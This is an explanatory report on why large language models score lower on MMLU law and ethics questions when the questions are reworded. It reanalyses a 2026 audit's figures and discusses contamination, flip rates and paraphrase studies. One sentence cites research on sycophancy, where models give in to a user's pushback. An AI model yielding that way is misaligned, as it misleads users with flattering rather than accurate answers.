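# Falls in AI accuracy on law and ethics questions when the wording changes, and what they mean for professional use

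## Exam questions as a measure of professional competence

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Several of the best-known benchmarks take their questions from the exams people sit to become lawyers or doctors, and high scores on them have been cited as evidence that a model performs at a professional's level. But the same models often do worse when someone rewords the questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reported that accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics. To judge what such a fall means for a client or a patient, we first need to know what the original scores measured.

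### How a multiple-choice benchmark produces a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the benchmark behind those figures. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, with one answer marked correct.

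In the original procedure, the tester gives the model a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, the new question, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the tester takes the most probable letter as its answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. Many later evaluations let the model write out a reply and use a program to extract the letter. Both methods score only the letter, so a model gets full credit for a lucky guess and none for a sound analysis that ends on the wrong letter.

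With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, and usually between 17% and 33% on a test of 100 questions. Guessing also raises the scores of models that know some of the answers. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will average 62.5%. Scores therefore need to be judged by how far they exceed 25%, and a fall from 60% to 40% removes more than half of that margin.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human scores for comparison on MMLU. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. For experts, they estimated 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where exam statistics existed (about 87% in medicine) and what they called an educated guess elsewhere. The largest GPT-3 model of 2020 scored 43.9% overall and close to chance on law and morality. Models have since closed the gap with the expert estimate. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes MMLU as relatively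 saturated among strong models, meaning that many now score near the top and the benchmark does little to separate them.

### What the questions look like

MMLU's Professional Law questions follow the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. Each has a short story, which lawyers call a fact pattern, followed by a question about its legal consequence. In one, a man cannot sleep on the night before his bar exam because his neighbor is having a party, and she hangs up when he calls to ask for quiet. He fetches a gun and fires through her living-room window at the ceiling, wanting only to damage the house, but the bullet ricochets and kills a guest. The options are murder, involuntary manslaughter, voluntary manslaughter and discharging a firearm in public. Nearly every detail bears on the answer. The man did not mean to kill anyone, yet under US common law extreme recklessness toward human life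 can be enough for murder. Rewording the story without the guests would change the legal question, because their presence is what makes the shot so reckless.

The answer key is not fully reliable either. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject for faults such as unclear wording, several defensible options and wrong keys. They found faults in more than 10% of the Professional Law sample, against an estimated 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, so even an excellent lawyer would not score 100%. They also noted that the law questions assume US jurisdiction without stating it, which would lower the score of an excellent English lawyer further.

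The usual question set for medicine is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 English questions from real and mock licensing exams, all freely available online, and cut each to four options by deleting a wrong one at random. Most of the difficulty is in the vignettes, which describe a patient in a long paragraph and then ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism. One vignette describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex on a recent trip. He has type 1 diabetes, his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The right answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the other options are lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The examiners presumably included the mother's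 arthritis to make lupus tempting. The test-taker doesn't have to interview the patient, though, because the question already gives every finding needed for the answer, in clinical language.

Each question in Moral Scenarios, the MMLU subject that later authors often label "ethics", presents two very short first-person stories and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly morally wrong. The version reproduced in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) adds "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". One pair is "I drive very fast when I'm on a racetrack" and "I drive very fast when I'm in the suburbs." The options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", and the expected answer here is "Not wrong, Wrong".

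The stories come from the ETHICS dataset, introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The team built it with English-speaking crowd workers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Other workers relabeled each story, and the team discarded those on which people disagreed. It also deliberately avoided dilemmas. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict common opinion on easy cases, which is quite different from the work of a hospital ethics committee. The paired format also lowers scores. A model that judges single stories correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get both stories right in only 64% of pairs.

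EvalScope, a software toolkit for running benchmarks, lists 1,534 test questions in MMLU's Professional Law subject and 895 in Moral Scenarios, together about 17% of the MMLU test set.

### How exam scores became claims about professionals

In law, claims of AI competence rested mostly on the bar exam. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) found that GPT-3.5 trailed human test-takers by about 17% on the multiple-choice part. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4 in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam and at human level on most of the professional and academic exams it took. The ABA Journal reported its multiple-choice score on the bar exam as 75.7%. Illinois Tech's press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) presented the pass as proof that an AI program can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

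A bar exam score is a doubtful measure of professional competence. Eric Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, questioned whether the exam is a good proxy for lawyerly competence even in people, and also disputed GPT-4's reported percentile. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Martínez put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers, but at only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys on the written parts, where candidates have to produce something resembling legal work.

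It was reasonable to take exams seriously. Licensing bodies use them because a person who can sort out 200 unfamiliar fact patterns has probably learned the rules behind them and will cope with the next one. This inference holds only if the questions are unfamiliar and the skill carries over to problems that are worded differently and don't come with four answer options. Both conditions are less certain for a language model than for a law graduate.

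### How exam questions reach training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar list four routes:

- Developers collect web text in bulk, and the benchmark's own files come along with it.
- Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions repeat a question or preserve its structure.
- The question-and-answer sets that developers use for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) contain benchmark-like items.
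- Someone includes the test questions deliberately to raise a score.

Developers try to filter test questions out of training data, usually by searching for shared strings of text, but this method can miss paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paraphrased the MMLU test questions until string matching no longer flagged them, then trained a small model, Llama 2 13B, on the paraphrases. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 85.9. They also found rephrased test items from a coding benchmark in a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated, so this kind of contamination can happen by accident.

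How much memorization affected results in law and ethics is harder to establish. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2020 that models had not memorized their exact questions, because accuracy was no higher in subjects whose wording was most predictable to the model and most sources kept questions and answers on separate pages. The questions have since been copied for years. They also counted fewer than 5,000 multistate bar questions available anywhere, a small pool for everyone to draw on. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a legal critique, argues that one must assume GPT-4 had potentially seen all earlier bar questions with their answers. Gema and colleagues offer a more direct hint: on Professional Law questions with faulty answer keys, some models matched the key at least as often as they did on sound questions. This suggests that they remembered the published answers, since legal reasoning should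 not lead a model to a mistaken key.

### Ways to change a question

Rewording is one way to test whether a score depends on familiar text, but "rewording" covers changes of very different strength. The following constructed question can go through each of them:

*Anna orally agrees to sell Ben her house for $300,000. They put nothing in writing, and Ben has neither paid nor moved in. Anna changes her mind. Under the general rule in US states, can Ben force the sale? (A) Yes, because they agreed on a price. (B) Yes, because a spoken promise is always binding. (C) No, because a contract to sell land needs a signed writing. (D) No, because Ben promised nothing in return.*

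The answer is C. Lawyers call the rule the statute of frauds.

| Change | The constructed question afterwards | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "By word of mouth, Ben and Anna settle on $300,000 for her house. There is no document, no money has changed hands and Ben lives elsewhere when Anna pulls out. Can he hold her to the deal?" | Same |
| Indirect reference | "The owner of a family dwelling and the ground beneath it promises aloud to transfer both for $300,000..." | Same |
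| Changed answer options | Same story, but the correct option moves from C to A, or "None of the above" takes its place | Same law, new letter or text |
| Typos and filler | "Anna oraly agrees to sel Ben her house. Ben has two dogs and drives a blue van..." | Same |
| Lay retelling | "Anna said I could have her house for 300 grand and we shook on it. Now she's backing out. Can I make her sell?" | Same, if the facts survive |
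| Changed facts | "...Before changing her mind, Anna signs a letter to Ben stating the address, the price and her promise to sell." | Changes to yes |

The first five changes should not affect the legal conclusion. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, state the requirement for paraphrases: "meaning-preserving rephrasings should yield meaning-preserving outputs". Changing the facts tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. A model that still answers "no" after Anna has signed the letter is consistent for the wrong reason, and may have matched the story to a familiar one.

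The boundary is easy to cross by mistake. If the rewriter changes "sell Ben her house" to "let Ben have her home", the new wording could describe a short lease, and in most states an oral lease of a year or less is enforceable. Faghih and colleagues call this meaning drift. The rewording has changed the question, so the old answer key may be wrong, in which case a model that answers the new question correctly loses a point. Filler carries the same risk. Mentioning Ben's dogs is harmless, but adding that he has paid, moved in and put on a new roof could change the answer, because courts sometimes enforce an oral sale after that kind of reliance.

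Lay retelling is the least tidy of the six because it can also leave out facts. Ben's version does not mention the state, or whether Anna ever confirmed the price by email, and a good lawyer would ask about both before answering. Even a light retelling can lead models to wrong answers. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, replaced clinical terms in MedQA questions with everyday equivalents. In one case this changed the names of diagnostic tests and the terms in the answer options, and two of their four small models switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

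### Accuracy and flip rate

After any of these changes a tester can compare two things. One is average accuracy before and after. The other is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, in either direction. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and then answers paraphrases of the same ten:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
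| Original | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 80% |
| Paraphrase | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | 80% |

Accuracy is the same in both rows, but four answers changed between correct and incorrect, a flip rate of 40%. Someone comparing models would treat the rows as equal, even though the change matters to a person who asked question 7 in the second wording.

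The fall in accuracy is the number of right-to-wrong changes minus the number of wrong-to-right changes, divided by the number of questions. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes at all, including switches from one wrong option to another. It can never be smaller than the fall in accuracy, but it can be much larger. Faghih and colleagues, working with factual and mathematical questions, found that average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points under paraphrase. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the majority grade across the paraphrases.

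A flip rate alone is just as incomplete. When Zhao and Yang put false health claims in front of questions, two models had nearly the same flip rate, about 19.5%, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) similarly object that, in studies where a user pushes back against an answer, a single flip rate doesn't distinguish a model that corrects itself from one that gives in to the user.

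A model may also contradict itself when someone asks the identical question twice, because many systems choose their words partly at random. If this happens 10% of the time, little of a 12% flip rate after paraphrasing can be attributed to the new wording. Testers can reduce the problem by switching off the random choice, as Faghih and colleagues did, or measure it by asking the original question again.

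## The 2026 audit that reported 19.8-point falls in law and ethics

Reddy M and Karmakar published their audit in March 2026. They tested six models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. All six date from 2024 or 2025, so none is current. They wanted to know whether high MMLU scores come from knowledge or from earlier exposure to the questions. They searched the web for copies of the questions, reworded some questions to see how far accuracy fell, and asked the models to fill in hidden pieces of text. The 19.8-point falls come from the rewording experiment, which used far fewer questions than the other two.

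### What the three experiments found

For the web search, the authors took 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. They flagged a question as contaminated if text they found online met two conditions, and they flagged 13.8% of the questions. Philosophy had the highest rate at 66.7%, or six of its nine questions.

The rewording experiment used about 100 other questions from six subjects, including law, ethics and computer science. GPT-4o rewrote each question in two ways, as a paraphrase and as an indirect reference, which describes the key people, things or concepts instead of naming them. The six models answered every version with temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. Under indirect reference, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points across the models, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Results varied considerably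 between models. DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy changed by just 3.1 points. The two OpenAI models also appeared robust.

The hidden-text experiment used TS-Guessing, a method that *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced for models whose training data is secret. The tester hides a wrong answer option, or an important word in the question, and asks the model to fill the gap. An examiner could have written many different wrong options, so a model that produces the exact one has probably seen the question. In the audit, the models on average restored the hidden option word for word on 14.2% of questions and partly on 45.8%, and they restored the hidden word on 47.4%. At least one of these signals appeared on 72.5% of questions.

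| Category | Flagged in the web search | Hidden option partly restored |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 18.1% (31 of 171) | 55.9% |
| Professional subjects | 12.7% (16 of 126) | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 12.1% (12 of 99) | 39.1% |
| Humanities | 10.3% (12 of 117) | 38.0% |

The percentages come from the audit. The counts in brackets are calculated from them, assuming nine questions per subject, and add up to the expected 71 of 513.

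Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that performance on MMLU's law questions substantially reflects familiarity with particular phrasings rather than legal analysis that would transfer to new problems. They also draw lessons for courts, regulators and medical practice. These are broad conclusions to draw from the rewording experiment, and its figures need a closer look.

### How many answers make up 19.8 points

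The published accuracies fit a design with 16 questions in each of six subjects, or 96 questions altogether. Six models answered each question, so every subject has 16 × 6 = 96 answers. The percentages for law and ethics then convert into whole numbers:

| Subject | Correct, original wording | Correct, indirect reference | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 61 of 96 (63.5%) | 42 of 96 (43.8%) | 19 answers (19.8 points) |
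| Ethics | 59 of 96 (61.5%) | 40 of 96 (41.7%) | 19 answers (19.8 points) |

At face value, this is a serious loss. Random guessing would get about 24 of the 96 law questions right, so the models' lead over guessing shrank from 37 correct answers to 18.

The sample is small, though. If all 96 answers were independent of one another, the usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two proportions would be

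1.96 × √(0.635 × 0.365 / 96 + 0.438 × 0.562 / 96) ≈ 0.138,

or about 14 points either way. The true fall in law could then be anything from 6 to 34 points. Ethics gives almost the same range.

But the answers are not independent, because six models answered the same 16 questions, and a confusing rewording may cause several models to fail at once. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question (here six) and ρ is the correlation between them. The audit gives no value for ρ. If ρ is a moderate 0.3, the 96 answers carry as much information as 38 independent ones, and the margin grows to 22 points. If the models always succeeded and failed together, the 96 answers would carry only as much information as 16, and the margin would be 34 points. With either margin, the range around the 19.8-point fall includes zero. Comparing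 each question with its own rewording could narrow the margins, since some questions are hard in any wording, but that requires the results for each question.

If all six models got the same three law questions right before the rewording and wrong after it, those questions would account for 18 of the 19 lost answers in law. The headline figure could therefore depend on a few questions.

Law and ethics also had the worst results of the six subjects. With samples this small, chance alone will make results differ between subjects, and the worst result will usually look worse than it would in a larger test. The fall may still be real, but a repeat of the experiment would be more likely to find a smaller fall in these two subjects than a larger one.

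### Two averages that should be equal

The audit reports its results both by model and by subject. Since every model answered every question, the two breakdowns contain the same 576 answers (96 questions × 6 models), and their averages have to agree. For the indirect-reference versions they do. For the original questions they don't:

| | Average over models | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|
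| Accuracy, original wording | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Correct answers out of 576 | about 354 | about 380 |
| Accuracy, indirect reference | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| Fall | 7.0 points | 11.5 points |

About 26 correct answers appear in one breakdown but not the other, which is too many for rounding to explain. The audit's overall result, a fall of 7.0 points, is the average over models. The average over subjects is a fall of 11.5 points.

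The mismatch is in the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Together these two models gave 192 answers to the original questions, so 26 missing correct answers would lower their average score by 13.5 points. The published totals aren't enough to tell whether the breakdown by model or the breakdown by subject is wrong. If the breakdown by model is wrong, both models did better on the original wording than the audit reports and lost more when the wording changed, so they only appear robust because of an error in the table. If the breakdown by subject is wrong, its scores for the original wording are too high by 4.5 points on average, and the falls in law and ethics may be nearer 15 points than 20.

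The choice between the two overall figures also affects the general conclusion. An overall fall of 7.0 points means about 40 fewer correct answers. Law and ethics account for 38 of these, so rewording lowered accuracy almost entirely in those two subjects. If the overall fall was 11.5 points, there were about 66 fewer correct answers, and accuracy in the other four subjects fell by about 7 points on average, which makes the effect fairly general.

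In a smaller inconsistency, the abstract and conclusion name law and ethics as the subjects with the largest falls, but the passage that compares the three experiments names computer science and law.

### DeepSeek-R1's 29%

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of working before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports an MMLU score of 90.8%, compared with 88.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 87.2% for GPT-4o. In the audit, it got 28 of 96 original questions right, four more than blind guessing would get on average. The audit's six subjects may be harder than MMLU as a whole, but even a model with a true accuracy of 75% would get about 72 right on average, and chance would rarely move that number by more than eight or nine.

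Reddy M and Karmakar attributed the anomaly to "distributed memorization", in which R1 stored the ideas in MMLU's questions but not the exact words, so it did not depend on familiar phrasing. This would explain a small fall but not the low starting score, because a model that had memorized the content of exam questions should do well on them. R1 was also built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page, so the two should share most of what they memorized during initial training.

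A simpler possibility is that the scoring program often failed to find R1's answer. DeepSeek explains in its API documentation that the model's working and its final answer arrive in separate fields, and that the limit on output length covers both. A tester who sets a short limit may cut the model off before it reaches an answer, and a tester who reads the wrong field will get the working instead. Either way, the reply counts as wrong. If R1 was right in 90.8% of the answers the program did read, a score of 28 would mean it read only about 31 of the 96 replies.

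The temperature setting may have added to the problem. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1, including for benchmarking, because other settings can cause endless repetition or incoherent text. DeepSeek used 0.6 in its own tests, while the audit used zero. How much this mattered depends on which service the audit used to access R1, since DeepSeek's own interface does not support a temperature setting for the model.

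R1's results in the hidden-text experiment support the same explanation. R1 never restored a hidden option or hidden word exactly, but it had the highest rate of partial restorations of the six models, 76.6%. The six models restored the hidden word 47.4% of the time on average, so the other five must have averaged about 57%. Even a model that had never seen MMLU would guess some missing words from the rest of the sentence, so R1's score of zero is hard to explain by how it stores what it has memorized. If the program compared the hidden text with a long passage of R1's working, exact matches would disappear and partial matches would become common, because the working discusses the subject of the question at length. The raw replies would show whether this happened.

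A known risk in this kind of research is mistaking the form of a reply for evidence of memory. *Uncovering the Tells*, a contamination audit from November 2026, includes scores for Anthropic's Claude models but does not interpret them. The audit found that these scores mostly reflected when a model stopped continuing a text and began to reply as an assistant.

R1's small change is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because a model already scoring near chance has little accuracy to lose. Excluding R1 could even make the headline figure larger. If R1 had no net change in law, the other five models lost 19 of 80 answers, a fall of nearly 24 points. Errors in the audit therefore did not necessarily exaggerate the fall.

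### Whether the rewritten questions kept their answers

Reddy M and Karmakar assume that each rewritten question has the same correct answer as the original. GPT-4o rewrote the questions, and they describe no check of its work. An expert could have checked the 16 questions in each subject in an afternoon.

Indirect reference is risky in a law question because the names of things often carry legal consequences. In a constructed example, a bicycle merchant signs a letter offering Ben ten bicycles, promises to keep the offer open for a month, and withdraws it after a week. The sales law of nearly every US state forbids this, because a merchant's signed promise to hold an offer open is binding even if the buyer paid nothing for it. If the rewriter avoids the word "merchant" and describes her as a woman with ten two-wheeled vehicles to sell, she could be a private seller, who would be free to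 withdraw the offer. This meaning drift would make the original answer key wrong.

Short moral stories have a similar weakness. In the pair about driving very fast, one driver does nothing wrong only because the driving happens on a racetrack. If the rewriter replaces "racetrack" with a vague description of a place where people drive, the reader may no longer be able to tell that this driver did nothing wrong.

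Some bad rewordings leave the answer unchanged but make the question longer or harder to follow, and a careful human would lose marks on those too. The audit has no human comparison group, such as law graduates answering both versions, to show how much of the fall comes from added difficulty.

GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested. It may process its own phrasing more easily than the other models do, and GPT-4o-mini, from the same company, may share some of that advantage. This is another reason to be cautious about the OpenAI models' apparent robustness, even if the arithmetic has an innocent explanation.

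### The link to contamination

Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the falls as a sign of memorization. They write that accuracy dropped most in "the highest-contamination domains" and that all three experiments rank the categories in the same order. Their figures give little support to either claim.

The reworded questions were not among the 513 that the audit searched for online, so we can't check whether the questions with copies on the web were the ones on which accuracy fell. We can only compare whole subjects, and that comparison gives little support to contamination as the explanation. Neither law nor ethics is on the audit's list of the most contaminated subjects. The audit classes law as a professional subject, a category with a slightly lower contamination rate than the sample as a whole. Accuracy fell as far on ethics as on law, although MMLU groups ethics with the humanities, which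 had the lowest rate in both the web search and the hidden-text experiment.

The ranking of the categories is also fragile. In professional subjects, 16 of 126 questions were flagged (12.7%), compared with 12 of 99 in the social sciences (12.1%). One more flagged question in the social sciences would have reversed the order. In the humanities, half of the 12 flagged questions came from philosophy.

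The audit also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. The authors calculated these figures from the share of flagged questions, using an assumed multiplier of 0.4, and did not measure them on the six models. The highest and lowest estimates are each about 0.3 times the corresponding highest and lowest category rates, so the estimates only restate the web search results on a different scale.

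The method they cite for this works differently. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define the estimated performance gain as a model's accuracy on the full benchmark minus its accuracy on the questions that look uncontaminated. Estimating the gain requires running the model, because the effect varies greatly. Meta's developers used the same measure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and found that 52% of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, overlapped with their training data. The overlap had virtually no effect on performance, although a fixed multiplier would have predicted a large gain.

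The evidence for MMLU itself is divided. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for 13,987 MMLU questions, many more than the audit did. They then checked whether the pages containing those questions were in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training data for language models. They flagged 29.1% of the questions, about twice the audit's rate, but the models they tested showed no consistent advantage on the flagged questions. Singh and colleagues, who could search the training data of the models they studied, estimated that contamination had raised the MMLU score of the largest Llama 1 model by 10 points or more.

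Part of the disagreement may come from how each team decided that a question was contaminated. Singh and colleagues tried four methods of matching text. They found a significant effect on MMLU for all seven models with the method that considers only the longest matching passage, but for no more than three models with any of the other three. A weak result from a web search therefore doesn't rule out contamination in a benchmark, but it does mean that finding a copy of a question online is little evidence of how much the copy helped.

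#### What a fall looks like without memorization

To attribute a fall in accuracy to memorization, a tester needs to know how far accuracy would fall in a model that had not memorized the questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show how much this baseline matters. They compared the accuracy of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU. They did the same for 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on benchmark questions.

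On one of these, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to an everyday description, models with no deliberate contamination did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases because the paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Models trained on the leaked test questions showed an average gap of 18.7 points across the benchmarks, after Xiao and Cheng had subtracted the gap of a clean model. The audit's 19.8-point fall could therefore have occurred with or without contamination, and there is no way to tell which because the audit didn't include a clean model for comparison.

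When Xiao and Cheng also applied the correction to public models, the typical model showed no extra loss on paraphrases, and in 95% of cases the extra loss was no more than 3.5 points. Their models are mostly older than those in the audit, and subtracting a baseline can hide contamination that the baseline model shares. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a raw fall in accuracy as a measure of memorization.

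#### What restoring hidden text can show

The hidden-text experiment is the audit's most direct evidence of memorization, but the 72.5% figure overstates how much the models memorized. Much of that figure comes from restoring single words in questions, and language models learn from the start to predict missing words. Anyone who reads that a patient has high blood sugar and "type 2 ___" can fill the gap without having seen the exam. Reddy M and Karmakar describe the rate as far above random chance, but that is too weak a comparison. Comparing it with the rate on new questions in the same style, which no model could have seen, would be more useful.

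In the original version of the test, Deng and colleagues removed questions with yes-or-no options, mathematical symbols, or two very similar options, because a model could work out the missing option. The audit describes no such filter. After filtering, GPT-4 still restored the exact MMLU option 57% of the time and ChatGPT 52%, while two small open models did so 1% of the time or less. When the team trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose to nearly 100%, which is strong evidence that the method responds to memorization. Even so, Deng and colleagues consider it less reliable than searching the training data directly.

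The audit's rate of exact restorations, 14.2%, is far lower than theirs. Leaving out R1's suspicious zero raises the rate to about 17%. That is compatible with some memorization of MMLU, which would be unsurprising, but it doesn't show that memorization caused the falls in law and ethics.

Other teams have found signs of contamination in both older and newer models. On *MMLU-CF* (2024), a benchmark with new questions in the style of MMLU, GPT-4o scored 73.4%, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Some of that gap must come from the new questions being harder. In tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) reports a contamination level of roughly 90% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 on one set of questions. Gemini was also more accurate than GPT-4.1 when answering directly (94.9% compared with 85.7%), but as a newer model it might have been more accurate even without contamination.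 Contamination is still a plausible explanation for the fall in law, though the audit doesn't show that it was the cause.

### Whether indirect reference resembles real use

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that the reworded questions "approximate real-world deployment", because real users don't phrase their problems in the exact words of a benchmark. This is true to an extent. If a model can answer legal questions only when they are worded like a bar exam, its exam score is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, and rewording the questions is a sensible way to test for this.

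But indirect reference is unlike the way people usually ask for advice. A tenant will say "landlord" and "deposit", and a lawyer will say "security deposit" and cite the statute. Neither will write about "the owner of a dwelling who retains a sum handed over at the start of the occupancy". The technique removes the names that laypeople and professionals rely on, so it may be a harsher test than real use.

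In other respects, the reworded question is much easier than a client's. Like the original, it supplies every fact needed and four options to choose from, while clients leave out facts, get others wrong, and often don't know what their legal question is. The University of Sydney essay *AI is failing humanity's last exam* (2026) points out that passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can counsel a nervous client or exercise judgment in an ambiguous situation. Rewording the questions doesn't test those skills either.

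Professionals also use tools that the models in the audit did not have. The commentary *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* points out that people have internet access at work but not in standardized tests, and argues for measuring how well models do real professional tasks. A lawyer who uses a model with access to statutes and cases may get better answers than the same model gives from memory, or worse ones if the model finds the wrong case. The audit did not test models with this access, so its results can't show whether it would raise or lower accuracy.

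Accuracy fell 19.8 points under indirect reference, but the number of extra wrong answers per hundred clients could be higher or lower than that. Estimating it requires questions written the way clients write them.

### What a replication would need

In the audit, six models together lost 19 of about 60 correct answers in law and ethics, where bad advice can do real harm, when the wording changed. This result is suggestive and justifies a proper test, but a law firm could not use it to decide how far to discount a benchmark score.

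A proper test would not be difficult. Measuring a fall of this kind in a single model to within 5 points either way takes about 730 questions per subject, by the same formula as before, and MMLU's Professional Law and Moral Scenarios subjects each have more than that. Reddy M and Karmakar propose a follow-up with 100 to 200 new questions per field. These would be written after the models' training data was collected, and tested on people beforehand to match their difficulty. They would deal with contamination much better than the original design, but even with 200 questions, the margin of error for one model would be nearly 10 points.

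Experts in the field also need to check the reworded questions, preferably without seeing the original answer key. If two lawyers agree on an answer that differs from the key, the tester should drop the question or correct the key. Rewording the newly written questions in the same way would supply the missing comparison. If accuracy falls as much on these questions, which no model has seen, memorization of the old questions is not the reason for the fall.

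Finally, the raw replies should be public. Readers could then check whether R1 got the law questions wrong or ran out of space before answering, and which of the two tables has the right scores for GPT-4o. They could also calculate the flip rate, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong when the wording changed, which can't be worked out from the audit's averages. A net loss of 19 correct answers in law could mean that 19 turned wrong and none turned right, or that 35 turned wrong and 16 turned right, in which case more than half of the 96 answers would have changed.

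## Large paraphrase experiments and the rival explanations of a fall

When a model's accuracy falls after rewording, as it did in the March 2026 audit, memorization is only one possible reason. The model may be sensitive to wording in general, including on questions it has never seen, or the rewriter may have changed the question's meaning. Several larger experiments help to separate these explanations because they included many more questions and often several paraphrases of each.

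### What each explanation predicts

| | Memorization | Wording sensitivity | Changed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of changed answers | Mostly right to wrong | Both directions | Mostly right to wrong, judged by the old key |
| Size of the fall | At most the boost that memorization gave | Many changed answers, small net fall | Grows with the share of faulty rewordings |
| Questions the model has never seen | No fall | About the same fall | About the same fall |
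| People who take both versions | No fall | Little or no fall | A similar fall, or agreement on a different answer |

Losing the benefit of memorization can lower a model's accuracy by no more than memorization had raised it. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 70% of the questions and has memorized the answers to a third of all questions, spread evenly between those it can work out and those it cannot. Memorization adds correct answers only for a third of the 30% it cannot work out, so its score rises from 70% to 80%. Even if rewording made every memorized answer useless, accuracy would fall by at most 10 points.

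If a model is sensitive to wording but the original wording is no clearer than the rewordings, its accuracy should not fall overall, because it would get some questions wrong that it had answered correctly and about as many right that it had missed. Accuracy falls when the rewordings are harder to follow on average, which is likely if examiners edited the originals carefully and a program wrote the new versions.

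When rewording changes a question's meaning, models lose points however good they are. Strong models may even lose more, because they follow the new meaning while the answer key still reflects the old one. Experts can check for changes in meaning by reading the questions, but few of the studies had them do so.

### Thirteen models and several wordings of each question

Faghih and colleagues took the most trouble over their paraphrases. They tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematical problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models wrote their own answers, with no options to choose from. Each paraphrase had to pass through four steps:

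1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the question, following a hint about structure (such as reordering the clauses) or tone (such as formal or casual).
2. A program discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two versions asked the same thing and carried the same assumptions.
4. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checked that each version implied the other.

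Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of GSM8K pairs and 98.0% of TruthfulQA pairs, and the rates for the other two benchmarks were in between.

GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases each on average, so even an error rate of 7.6% would leave about half of the questions with at least one faulty paraphrase if the faults fell at random. Most of these faults cannot have changed the correct answer, though, because GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades on only 15% of the GSM8K questions.

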